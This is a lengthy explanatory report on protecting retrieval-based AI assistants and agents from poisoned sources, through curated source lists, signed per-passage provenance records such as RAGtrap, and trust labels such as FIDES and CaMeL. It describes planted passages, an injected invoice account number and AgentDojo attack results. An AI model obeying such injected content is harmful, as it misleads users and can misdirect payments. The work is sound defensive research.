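Medical librarians were choosing sources long before language models existed. A committee of outside experts advises the US National Library of Medicine on which journals to include in MEDLINE, its main database of medical literature. The committee assesses whole journals, which saves work in the same way as checking the suppliers of text instead of each passage.

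PubMed, the library's public search site, covers more than the MEDLINE journals. It also keeps records of retracted papers, with a retraction notice. A person who opens the record sees the notice, but a retrieved passage may not include it.

GOV.UK Chat, a large example from government, answers questions using only the guidance on the UK government's website. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a detailed record of the system in October 2025. The website has more than 700,000 pages. A filter keeps about 100,000 of them, and the software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages.

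The filter's main purpose is to remove types of document that are likely to contain personal data, not to ensure accuracy. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains that the government sometimes has to publish such data for legal reasons. A secondary aim is to remove content that does not suit a chatbot. The software makes these decisions from metadata, the descriptive information attached to each document, so nobody has to read 700,000 pages.

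The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team reviewed every type of document on the site and worked with content design specialists to give each type a weight. The system combines these weights with similarity so that more current and relevant pages rank higher. The specialists only had to assess types of document, not individual pages.

Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index. If the guidance does not fully answer a question, the designers would rather the system give a partial answer with the gap made clear, or no answer, than mislead the user. Every answer links to the pages it draws on.

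In its audits, the team uses automatic scoring and reviews conversation logs with content designers and subject experts from several departments. The Government Digital Service scores "groundedness", meaning whether an answer follows the retrieved text, separately from factual accuracy, which it checks against GOV.UK. Neither score measures whether GOV.UK itself is right. That seems acceptable for a question about renewing a passport, because the government makes the rules, but it would be a weaker standard for a disputed scientific question.

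The October 2025 test was limited to 2,000 users over four weeks, and in May 2026 the team began opening the service to all GOV.UK app users. DSIT claims the service's accuracy beats industry standards but gives no figures, so the design is better documented than the results.

A second government assistant uses a more specific list. According to *DBT AI chatbot*, a record of the chat service on business.gov.uk, the developers supply particular web addresses and the tool finds their content through Microsoft Bing's index. The department chooses the pages but relies on Bing to update its index when one changes.

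### Wikipedia's list of assessed sources

Wikipedia's editors, who don't have to be experts, have kept a public list of source ratings since 2018. The ratings summarize the editors' discussions of newspapers, websites and other publications that come up repeatedly. They run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which rules out nearly all use. Editors can also blacklist a site, usually because people keep adding spam links to it.

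Some entries cover only part of a publication's output. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over. They reached no consensus on the next two years, and rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They may also limit a rating to certain subjects. A hospital could likewise rate sources by period and subject and, as the editors do, link each rating to the discussion behind it.

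The introduction to Wikipedia's list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* describes the list as non-exhaustive and stresses that context matters when using it. A source may be missing only because nobody has argued about it. A developer who permitted only the "generally reliable" entries would therefore exclude many good specialist publications.

According to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions*, any editor may update the list, so its authority comes from open discussion rather than credentials. Decisions on political subjects can be bitterly disputed. In 2024 some 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision to rate it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Expert panels would face similar disputes about who should sit on them.

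Judgments about sources also vary between Wikipedia's language editions. In 2022 an EU team that monitors disinformation reported that the Russian, Arabic and Spanish editions, among others, were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. A multilingual assistant that drew on all these editions would benefit only partly from the English edition's judgments.

### Allowed domains in web-search tools

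Developers can restrict live web search to a list of chosen domains. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* can restrict results to as many as 20 "preferred" domains and exclude up to 2,000. xAI's *Web Search* accepts up to five allowed or five blocked domains, but not both in one request. Five domains may be enough for a company that wants answers from its own sites, but they are unlikely to cover a field of medicine.

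A list of allowed domains is much closer to expert vetting than a list of blocked ones. Somebody must know about a bad site to block it, and a propagandist can cheaply register another domain. An allowed list excludes the new site even if nobody has heard of it. However, the tool described in the Agents API version of OpenAI's *Web search* applies no domain filter unless the developer sets one.

Small details in how domains are matched can defeat the purpose of a list. In Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for a main domain also covers its subdomains, but an entry for a subdomain covers only that one, so allowing www.who.int would leave out iris.who.int, where the World Health Organization keeps its library of publications. An entry can also include a path, such as example.com/blog, but this works only for searching. The tool that fetches whole pages compares only domains, so an entry with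 a path never matches. If a developer tried to block one section of a website this way, the model could still fetch its pages directly.

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, an organisation can set its own list of permitted domains, which individual requests can narrow but not widen. A hospital's librarian could then approve the sources once, and a programmer could not add unapproved sites later.

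One of OpenAI's code examples shows the limits of choosing sources by domain. Its query is about how doctors use the drug semaglutide to treat diabetes, and its filter allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. ClinicalTrials.gov is a registry in which the organisations running trials describe their own studies, and the site warns that a listing does not mean the US government has evaluated the study. The filter treats such a listing and an official drug label as equally acceptable. It also could not apply Wikipedia's verdict on CNET, because the reliable and unreliable articles share one domain.

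Filters may also fail. In the forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests of OpenAI's tool. The report is unconfirmed, but it is a good reason to check the consulted pages against the list of permitted ones, which software can do after every answer.

### A filtered collection against Google Search

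Critics of vetting worry that a restricted collection will leave out too much. Lyu, Duan and colleagues tested a related question in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) by comparing CompactDS, a collection they built, with Google Search on five sets of exam-style questions, in subjects from law and medicine to competition mathematics.

To build it, they started with a copy of the public web and used automatic filters, including a classifier that scores text for educational value, to reduce it from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They then added Wikipedia, books, academic papers, educational documents, mathematics, program code and question-and-answer forums, bringing the total to about 380 billion words. People chose the types of source, but no expert approved the 639 million documents.

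The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

| Text given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3 |
| Three passages from Google Search results | 51.3 |
| Three passages from CompactDS | 54.1 |
| Ten passages from CompactDS | 55.1 |

Lyu and colleagues compare CompactDS's score of 55.1 with Google's 51.3, but CompactDS supplied ten passages and Google supplied three. When both supply three, CompactDS's lead falls from 3.8 points to 2.8, although the passages from Google could be twice as long.

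The team's precautions against cheating may also have favoured CompactDS. Exam questions are widely available online, often with answers, so the team removed any paragraph from Google's results that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. For CompactDS, they removed only paragraphs with a much larger overlap. On MMLU Pro, one of the harder exams, the filtering lowered Google's score from 46.4 to 42.8. Even the higher score was well below CompactDS's 53.1, so the filtering probably does not explain the whole lead. Many of the pages Google found also failed to load or blocked automated access.

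The advantage disappeared with QwQ 32B, a stronger reasoning model. CompactDS and Google tied at 63.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Google was slightly ahead in mathematics, by 94.0 to 93.2. These results suggest only that discarding four fifths of the web copy did not put the collection at a disadvantage to web search on these exams. Exams are a favourable case for such a collection because they mostly test settled knowledge, not recent news.

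The tests of individual sources are more worrying for anyone planning a narrow expert list. PubMed alone left the average almost unchanged, at 48.4, and a collection of physics, mathematics and computing papers lowered it slightly, to 48.0. Educational text alone raised it to 51.3. All the sources together reached 52.2 with the same simple search method, and in a preliminary test the scores fell when the team removed four of the least useful sources. A source's prestige was evidently a poor guide to how much it helped with these questions, which is a reason to build a list by starting from the questions it needs to help answer.

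Lyu and colleagues planted no false passages in either collection, so their experiment measured accuracy and not resistance to attack. CompactDS also includes posts from Reddit, where anyone can write, and a filter that selects for educational value might well let through a false passage written like a textbook.

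## The case for recording and verifying where every passage came from

A list of approved sources starts to go out of date as soon as reviewers finish it. A clinic may let its domain name lapse and somebody else may buy it, or an attacker may take over a trusted author's account. Reviewers also make mistakes. Supporters of verified origin therefore want a system that can identify the supplier of any passage, prove that nobody has altered the passage since it arrived, and remove everything that came from a supplier that turns out to be bad.

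Suppose the hospital with the blood-thinner assistant learns that someone took over one of its approved websites in the spring. If the staff have a provenance record for every passage, they can find and delete the ones that came from that site. Otherwise, they may have to rebuild the whole collection. Similarly, food companies cannot test every jar for contamination, but they can use batch numbers to identify which ones to recall.

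Software can also check origin where experts are scarce. Verifying a signature takes no knowledge of a passage's subject or language, so a system can do it for every passage instead of a sample. The result does not depend on how convincing the text is, which helps when the writer is trying to mislead the model. Supporters argue that some bad text will get in under any policy, and that good records let an operator find and remove it quickly. They do not claim that a passage with a good record must be true. The same records can support trust labels, which limit what an agent may do based on a passage.

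### What to record at each stage

There are four points in the life of a passage at which a record is useful.

| Point | Who makes the record | What it should contain | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The publisher | A signature over the text, with its version and date | Whether the named publisher released exactly this text |
| Ingestion (loading into the collection) | The system's operator | Source identity, address, time of arrival and a hash of each passage | Who supplied the passage, and whether it has changed since |
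| Retrieval | The system | The question, the time and the identifiers of the passages placed in the context | Which passages could have influenced an answer |
| Answer | The system | A hash of the answer, the passages it cites and the model's version | Whether the answer under investigation is the one the system gave |

A gap at one point makes the records at the others less useful. Without a publisher's signature, the operator can record only where the software found the text. If there is no retrieval log, the hospital can delete the bad passages but cannot find the doctors who have already read answers based on them, and in medicine finding those doctors may be more urgent.

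Some research prototypes address the last point. Kapelinski and Kreutz describe a design that issues signed receipts for the evidence behind each answer, and auditors can verify these receipts offline. Another prototype, D-RAG, puts a hash of the answer on a blockchain so that the user can detect tampering.

Each passage needs its own ingestion record because the system retrieves passages, not whole documents. A single record for a forum thread or wiki page also cannot distinguish between honest and dishonest contributors.

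### The record that RAGtrap keeps

RAGtrap, a prototype by Kapelinski and Kreutz, makes such a record for every passage. It is a gate between the program that loads documents and the index. They presented it in 2026 at the student research workshop of a Brazilian cybersecurity conference and have released the code. Earlier systems had already signed individual pieces of data, and the only contribution Kapelinski and Kreutz claim is how they use the records after an incident.

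They print one complete record, for a passage from a page about Paris.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Passage identifier | doc-42::c3 | Names the passage within the collection |
| Source address | A page on example.org | Shows where the software found the text |
| Source identity | example.org | Names the party that supplied it |
| Content hash | 82604b5b… | Reveals any later change to the passage |
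| Detector verdicts | "Benign" for entropy and for repetition | Keeps the results of two automatic checks made on arrival |
| Timestamp | 4 August 2026, 05:38 | Shows when the passage arrived |
| Granularity | Chunk | Shows that the record covers one passage |
| Signer's name and identity | Ed25519, with an identifier for the key | Shows which key made the signature |
| Signature | f90d7ba9… | Lets anyone with the public key check all the other fields |

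The source identity is the hardest field to fill in well. In this example it is the domain name. That works for a company's own website, but on a forum it would treat all users as one supplier, so revoking a single dishonest poster would delete everyone's posts. Using account names instead would let a banned poster return under a new name. RAGtrap does not solve this problem, because the gate records whatever source identity it is given.

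To make a record, the gate first computes the SHA-256 hash of the passage's exact bytes, without tidying up spaces or punctuation. It then runs the detectors and notes their verdicts. The prototype admits the passage whatever they find, though Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend that a live system quarantine suspicious ones. Next, the gate puts the fields into a fixed order and a compact format, so that anyone who rebuilds the record later gets the same bytes. Finally it signs those bytes with Ed25519, a widely used signature method:

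h = SHA-256(passage)

σ = Sign(private key, record containing h)

The signature σ protects the record from undetected changes, but it doesn't show that the record belongs to the passage. If someone attached a genuine record to a different passage, the signature would still verify, so the software also has to recompute the passage's hash and compare it with the h in the record.

Kapelinski and Kreutz also timed a simpler method, HMAC, which took 29.0 microseconds (millionths of a second) per record, compared with 55.7 for Ed25519. With HMAC, the same secret key both makes and checks the code, so an outside auditor who could check the hospital's records could also forge them. Ed25519 avoids this problem and adds little time. At the measured speed, one processor thread could sign the 4.4 million passages in the largest test in about four minutes.

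Storing the records takes 575 MB per million passages, or 575 bytes each. Each record is more than half the size of a 1,000-character passage like those in LangChain's tutorial, but the added storage should be manageable for most collections.

### Tracing a passage and revoking its source

RAGtrap keeps two indices alongside the collection, one for looking up passages by content hash and the other for looking them up by source identity.

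Suppose a doctor reports a wrong dose, and a pharmacist finds the false passage behind it. To trace the passage, the software hashes it and looks up the hash in an index. If no record matches, or the matching records name more than one source, the software returns no answer. Otherwise, it verifies the signature on a matching record and returns the source's identity.

The hospital's staff then confirm that this source is compromised and revoke it. The software deletes every passage listed under the source, removes the passages' entries from both indices, and marks the source so that the gate blocks its later content. The search system must also delete the embeddings and any cached copies, a step Kapelinski and Kreutz leave to the host application.

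In the published procedure, revocation deletes the provenance records along with the passages. Investigators may still need those records to find earlier answers that relied on the deleted text, so operators would do better to copy the records to a permanent log first.

The trace also identifies no supplier when two or more provide identical text, as can happen when dozens of sites carry the same news agency story. Revoking one of these sites deletes only its own copies, so a false story would remain in the collection under the other sites' names. The operator could find the remaining copies through the content-hash index, but only before revocation removes the hash from view.

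### How it compares with inferring the culprit

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested RAGtrap on planted passages from Zou and colleagues' experiment. For each of 100 questions, they took the ten highest-ranked passages, giving 1,000 suspect passages, half of them planted. They also ran RAGForensics and RAGOrigin on the same passages. Both methods use a language model to infer which passages are planted, and neither needs any records.

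| | RAGtrap | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per suspect | 78.7 microseconds | 1.7 seconds | 64.5 milliseconds |
| Model requests for 1,000 suspects | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| What it returns | The recorded supplier | A verdict on the passage | A verdict on the passage |

The lookup took under a tenth of a second for all 1,000 suspects, compared with about 28 minutes for RAGForensics and about 65 seconds for RAGOrigin. That makes it 21,026 times faster than RAGForensics and 819 times faster than RAGOrigin, but few investigators would mind waiting 65 seconds, so the speed matters less than it seems from the ratios.

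More usefully, RAGtrap identifies a passage's supplier, which lets the operator find everything else that supplier added. But it cannot detect whether a passage was planted. RAGOrigin flagged practically all of the planted passages and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean ones, while RAGForensics flagged 96% of the planted passages and 13% of the clean ones. Both used a small local model instead of the hosted models in their original papers. An operator could use RAGOrigin to identify a planted passage and RAGtrap to find out where it came from. If nobody kept records when the collection was built, only inference methods such as RAGOrigin and RAGForensics are available.

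RAGtrap traced 495 of the 500 planted passages, a recall of 0.99. The other five had text that also appeared under a clean source identity. Kapelinski and Kreutz then altered a random share of the suspect texts before looking them up. Recall fell to 0.69 when each text had a 30% chance of alteration, and to 0.50 when the chance was 50%.

These lower figures follow almost directly from the use of exact hashes. An altered text never matches, so if p is the share of altered texts,

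recall ≈ 0.99 × (1 − p)

which gives 0.69 and 0.50. The experiment does not show how often real investigators would be working from altered text. That depends on where they get it. Text that they copy from a chat log or download again from the website may differ by a single space, and a PDF may yield slightly different text when another program reads it. If the retrieval log contains passage identifiers, they can fetch the stored passage and its bytes will match exactly.

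### What the revocation test can establish

To test revocation, Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents that contained 672 clean passages in total, then added three planted passages to each document. Deleting every affected document removed all 1,290 passages, 52% of which were clean. Revoking the attacker's source identity removed the 618 planted passages and no clean ones.

When each document contained only one planted passage, deleting whole documents removed 878 passages, 77% of which were clean. These documents were short, averaging about three clean passages each. A hospital that deleted a 200-page manual because of one bad paragraph would lose far more good text.

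The perfect result for revocation partly follows from how Kapelinski and Kreutz set up the test. The original data did not record who supplied each passage, so they used the attack labels to assign the attacker's identity to every planted passage and other identities to the clean ones. If the software worked, revoking the attacker had to remove exactly the planted passages. The test shows that the index and deletion code work, but not that a gate could tell the attacker's paragraph from the rest of a wiki page when both arrive from the same address. The gate would need the wiki's edit history to do that.

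Real sources may also be harder to sort into good and bad. A medical site might publish sound advice for ten years before someone takes it over, and the published procedure would delete everything from the site, including that advice. Since each record has a timestamp, an operator could write a narrower procedure that removes only what arrived after the takeover. If an attacker supplied text through several unrelated sites, the operator would have to discover each site and revoke it separately.

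Finding and deleting 100 passages among 4,364,162 was again impressively fast with the source index, taking 42.8 microseconds compared with 208 milliseconds for a scan of the whole collection. These times are hard to apply to a real system because everything was in the computer's memory and they exclude a real database, network delays and the clearing of caches.

RAGtrap also depends on a trustworthy operator. Anyone who holds the private key and can write to the collection can replace a passage and sign a new record for it. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest dividing control of the key among several parties. Recovery begins only after someone notices a problem, and until then the planted text continues to affect the model's answers. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's check, a small model gave the attacker's answer to 98 of the 100 questions.

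### A common way to describe history

A hospital can use RAGtrap's format internally, but text often passes through several organisations before it reaches a model, and each needs to read the others' records. For example, a ministry might write a guideline, a medical publisher reformat it, and the hospital split it into passages.

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for recording provenance. Wang and colleagues cite it as one basis for their own account of AI agents' histories. PROV describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a passage. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened, so the term covers more than AI agents.

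The hospital's guideline might have this history:

- The health ministry (agent) is responsible for the guideline (entity).
- The hospital's loading program (agent) carries out the splitting (activity).
- The splitting uses the guideline and produces passage 12 (entity).
- Answering a doctor's question (activity) uses passage 12 and produces an answer (entity).

Software can follow these links backwards from the answer to the ministry. If the ministry withdraws the guideline, the software can also follow the links forwards to find every passage and answer that depended on it. This could find text that a hash lookup would miss. If an agent reads passage 12 and saves a note in its own words, the note will have a different hash from the passage, but a link would still connect the two.

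The software has to create that link when the agent writes the note, but an agent that has just read twenty passages could have drawn on any of them. Wang and colleagues handle this uncertainty by marking some links as "candidates", meaning that the content may have contributed to the note but nobody has established that it supports the claim. Removing every note with a candidate link to a bad source would be cautious, but it would also remove some good notes.

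PROV supplies a vocabulary for recording provenance, but anyone can write a false history in the correct format. Organisations that exchange these histories therefore also need signatures.

### Content Credentials and the trouble with plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, has developed a standard for signed histories that travel with a file. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how the publisher's software gathers statements about the file, called assertions, and wraps them in a claim, which it signs. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. The assertions can include a history of changes, such as cropping a picture or translating a text.

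The signatures rely on X.509 certificates, which C2PA (2025) chose partly because secure web connections and signed PDFs already use them. A certificate ties a public key to a named party. An authority signs the certificate, and the reader's software accepts certificates from authorities it trusts.

The standard works best for media files. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists common image, video and audio formats, along with PDF and Office documents. A hospital that loads guidelines as PDFs could therefore check the publisher's signature, if the publisher had added one. Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest. In its implementation guidance, C2PA treats text as not supporting embedding and offers a separate manifest repository as an alternative.

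More recent versions of the standard do put manifests inside text. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) dated 5 January, includes a method that stores the manifest in invisible characters called variation selectors. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 of them, and they normally choose between different forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write any data as a string of variation selectors. The data can survive copying and pasting.

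Constable and Hadley (2026), who work on Unicode, object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA's method of storing metadata in invisible characters breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. Unicode has already abandoned several attempts to carry such information this way. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's version is unlikely to interfere with search. Their paper is meant to start a discussion and does not represent a Unicode decision. They suspect that the urgency behind the method may come from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text. If so, C2PA designed it for a purpose other than helping retrieval systems check their sources.

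Version 2.4 also lets a publisher put the manifest in a block of encoded characters in a structured file, or in a script or link element of a web page, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the PyPI page for a free software library.

A retrieval system could easily lose the manifest in any of these forms. LangChain's tutorial program keeps only the title, header and body of a page, so it would probably discard a script element. Splitting the text into passages would leave an invisible manifest in only a few of them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* that operators check documents for hidden content, which may include injected instructions. A filter that strips invisible characters for this reason would also remove an invisible manifest.

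The simplest solution is to verify the publisher's signature when a document is ingested, before it is split into passages, and copy the result into each passage's record. Anyone who later checks a passage must then trust that the operator did this honestly.

### Signing a document once and checking one passage

A publisher can remove the need for that trust with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Suppose a guideline has four passages with hashes a, b, c and d. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together, the publisher computes

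ab = H(a ‖ b)

cd = H(c ‖ d)

root = H(ab ‖ cd)

and signs only the root. A reader who has the third passage hashes it to get c. The publisher supplies d, ab and the signed root, and the reader checks that H(ab ‖ H(c ‖ d)) equals the root. If it does, the passage belongs to the signed document, and the reader never needs to see the other three passages.

The proof stays short even for a huge collection. It would need only 23 extra hashes for the 4.4 million passages in Kapelinski and Kreutz's largest test. They describe a system, MerkleSpeech, that already uses this method for segments of speech recordings. The method is harder to apply to retrieved text, because the publisher has to fix passage boundaries in advance and every retrieval system splits documents in its own way.

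### A public log of signatures

A publisher may also be unaware of a valid signature made in its name. If a thief steals the ministry's private key and signs a false guideline, readers' software will accept it and the ministry may never find out. Sigstore, a service for signing software, reduces this risk. A developer proves her identity through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, so she has no long-term key to steal. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

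The log has to be one that nobody can secretly rewrite. In a simple version, each entry is hashed together with the result for the entry before it:

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Changing an old entry changes every later value of L, so anyone who has kept a recent value will notice. Sigstore uses a tree of hashes, which has the same effect and makes single entries quicker to check.

A ministry could watch such a log for guidelines that someone else had signed in its name. The log would not stop an insider with valid access, but it would leave evidence. As Kapelinski and Kreutz note, Sigstore signs whole files. A retrieval system that used it would still need its own records for passages.

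### Official and industry guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended many of these measures in joint advice on AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

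NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends both expert vetting and verified origin. It advises organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible and to log where data came from and how it moved through the system. It also recommends that the person who makes each revision sign it. The records should be kept in a signed database that allows additions but prevents any single party from altering the data unnoticed. RAGtrap would not meet that standard, because its operator controls both the text and the key.

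The agencies recommend storing a hash of each item when a curator lists it, because websites can change hands after approval. Anyone who downloads the item later should discard it if its hash does not match. This check would protect the hospital from the new owner of a lapsed domain. The check would also reject every legitimate update, so a reviewer would have to approve each new version.

Much of this advice concerns training data, and some of it works poorly for retrieval. For data gathered by crawling the web, the agencies call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and prefer to rely on agreement among many sites. Checking for agreement could work for a well-covered subject, but only one page described Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship. The agencies also advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust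 infrastructure exists. They recommend content credentials for tracking where content came from, but warn that these do not show whether it is true.

OWASP addresses the same issues in its 2025 list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends tracking the origins and transformations of data, vetting suppliers rigorously and keeping track of versions. In the entry on vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings, OWASP tells operators to accept data only from verified sources, audit the collection regularly and keep retrieval logs that nobody can change. The hospital could use such logs to find the answers affected by a bad source.

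OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list on 3 August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirms that both risks are still on it. According to a summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth and vector stores from eighth to ninth. Practitioners' votes make up three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents one quarter, so these small drops do not show that attacks have become rarer.

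An organisation could follow most of this guidance with one record per dataset. OWASP and RAND both suggest CycloneDX, a format for listing a system's components, including its datasets. Such a list could show that the hospital had loaded the ministry's guidelines, but staff would need more detailed records to trace a single paragraph.

### How far adoption has got

Retrieval is common. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a 2024 survey of 600 IT leaders at large companies, 51% of whom used RAG in their AI applications. But nobody seems to have published figures on how many retrieval systems record where each passage came from. Kapelinski and Kreutz also cite a 2026 review which found that research on defending RAG systems paid limited attention to provenance and to undoing damage.

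Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported protecting the traces against tampering. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person checked their coding of the works. Seventeen of the works had not been peer reviewed. The review covered published research and standards, and companies may keep better records than they describe in public.

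Publishers have little reason to sign text at publication if retrieval systems don't check the signatures, and developers have little reason to check for signatures that hardly any text carries. Records at ingestion don't depend on anyone else's cooperation, so the hospital can begin making them with the next document it loads and add publishers' signatures if they become available.

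## Letting the origin of data limit what an agent may do

A provenance record helps the hospital clean up after somebody discovers a bad source. An agent that can pay bills or send email may do damage long before that. Some supporters of verified origin therefore want software to check, before each important action, where the agent's information came from, and to block the action if any of it came from a source the operator doesn't trust.

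The method is information-flow control, which computer scientists developed for ordinary programs in the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a trust label based on who supplied it, not on its content. Software outside the model keeps the labels and checks them before a tool runs.

### How labels combine

The simplest scheme has two levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. If the agent derives some new data z from several pieces x₁ to xₙ, then z takes the lowest trust among them:

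trust(z) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

Anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted, even if it draws on ten trusted documents and only one untrusted email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to everything the model writes, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a particular sentence. A summary of a web page is as untrusted as the page, even if the model wrote it entirely in its own words.

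Labels can also list who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the two rules as one. With R as the set of permitted readers and t as the trust level, data from two sources gets the label

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

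Adding more data can leave a label unchanged or make it stricter, but can never relax it.

The operator then decides which actions to protect, such as paying, deleting or sending something outside the company. The software allows a protected action only if the model chose it in a context with trust 1. It can also block data from being sent to anyone outside that data's set of readers, which would limit leaks like the one in EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues point out that the readers rule alone wouldn't stop an injected instruction from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal and to whom.

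### An invoice with two account numbers

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a paper supplier. The agent looks up the supplier in the company's approved records, which list an account ending in 4471. It then opens the email with the invoice, which is for £2,400 and includes a notice that the supplier has moved to an account ending in 9032.

| Data | Supplied by | Trust |
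|---|---|---|
| The request to pay | The clerk | 1 |
| Supplier record, account 4471 | The company's finance staff | 1 |
| Email, £2,400 and account 9032 | An outside sender | 0 |
| The context after the agent reads all three | min(1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| The payment the model proposes | That context | 0 |

The payment tool requires trust 1, so the software blocks the payment or asks the clerk to approve it. It would do this even if the model had ignored the email's account number and chosen 4471, because the check uses only the labels. The check is safe but not very helpful, since nearly every invoice arrives from outside.

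A finer rule gives each part of the payment its own label. The account number must come from a trusted source, but the amount can come from the email. For this to work, the model that chooses the action must not read the email. The software stores the email under a name, such as EMAIL_1, and shows the model only that name. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the amount and stores it under another name. If the first model then requests a payment of that amount to the account in the supplier record, the software allows it. If it uses an account number extracted from EMAIL_1, the software stops the payment because that number has trust 0.

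The sender could still inflate the amount, so the company would also need a spending limit or a purchase order to check it against.

The labels are also the same whether the email comes from a fraudster or from a supplier that really has changed banks. To find out which, the clerk has to call the supplier, using the phone number in the approved record. If she instead copies the new account number from the email into the record, it gets trust 1 and the next payment to that account will pass every check.

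### What the rule guarantees

If two runs of the first version of this agent differ only in the content of the outside email, they are identical until the agent opens it. After that, the context has trust 0 in both runs, so the software refuses every protected action. The sender therefore cannot change which protected actions the agent takes. In the version with hidden data, the model never sees the email's text, so the sender can influence only the details that the operator has left open, such as the amount.

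This argument holds only if the labels are right, the operator has protected every dangerous tool, and the tools behave as specified. It no longer applies once a person approves an exception.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false statements in an answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction in one of the emails could make the second model produce an empty summary, and the agent would still send it because the user had asked for a message to that colleague. A doctor who asks the hospital's assistant about a dose gets no protection from these rules, since the assistant only writes text. The rules also don't help when a model misunderstands a trusted request.

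An agent can also leak some private information, because anyone who sees which tools it calls, and in what order, may learn something about the data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues chose not to block this leak because doing so would have ruled out too many useful tasks.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 hide untrusted data from the model that makes the plan. One is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, which writes its plan in program code, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL stores the results from tools in named variables, and the plan cannot depend on their contents. This works for a request to pay an invoice to the account on record, but not for a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

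FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a result only if showing it would lower the trust label of the context. The planning model can open a hidden result and lower that label, or it can query the second model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it might query whether any email requests a meeting and allow only yes or no. An attacker could force a yes, but one word is too short to carry an injected instruction, so an operator might reasonably accept the answer.

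Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 goals for an attacker. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and one strong standard attack. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, excluding cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
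|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data stopped most attacks and the checks stopped the rest, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Average completion across the four areas fell from about 84% for the ordinary agent in the first row to 50%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, somewhat less than these figures imply. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent had to pass the same checks.

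Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule is supposed to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden results. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The zero in the last row depends on how the team labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator labeling a real company's data won't have a list of future attacks to work from.

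### When labels spread too far

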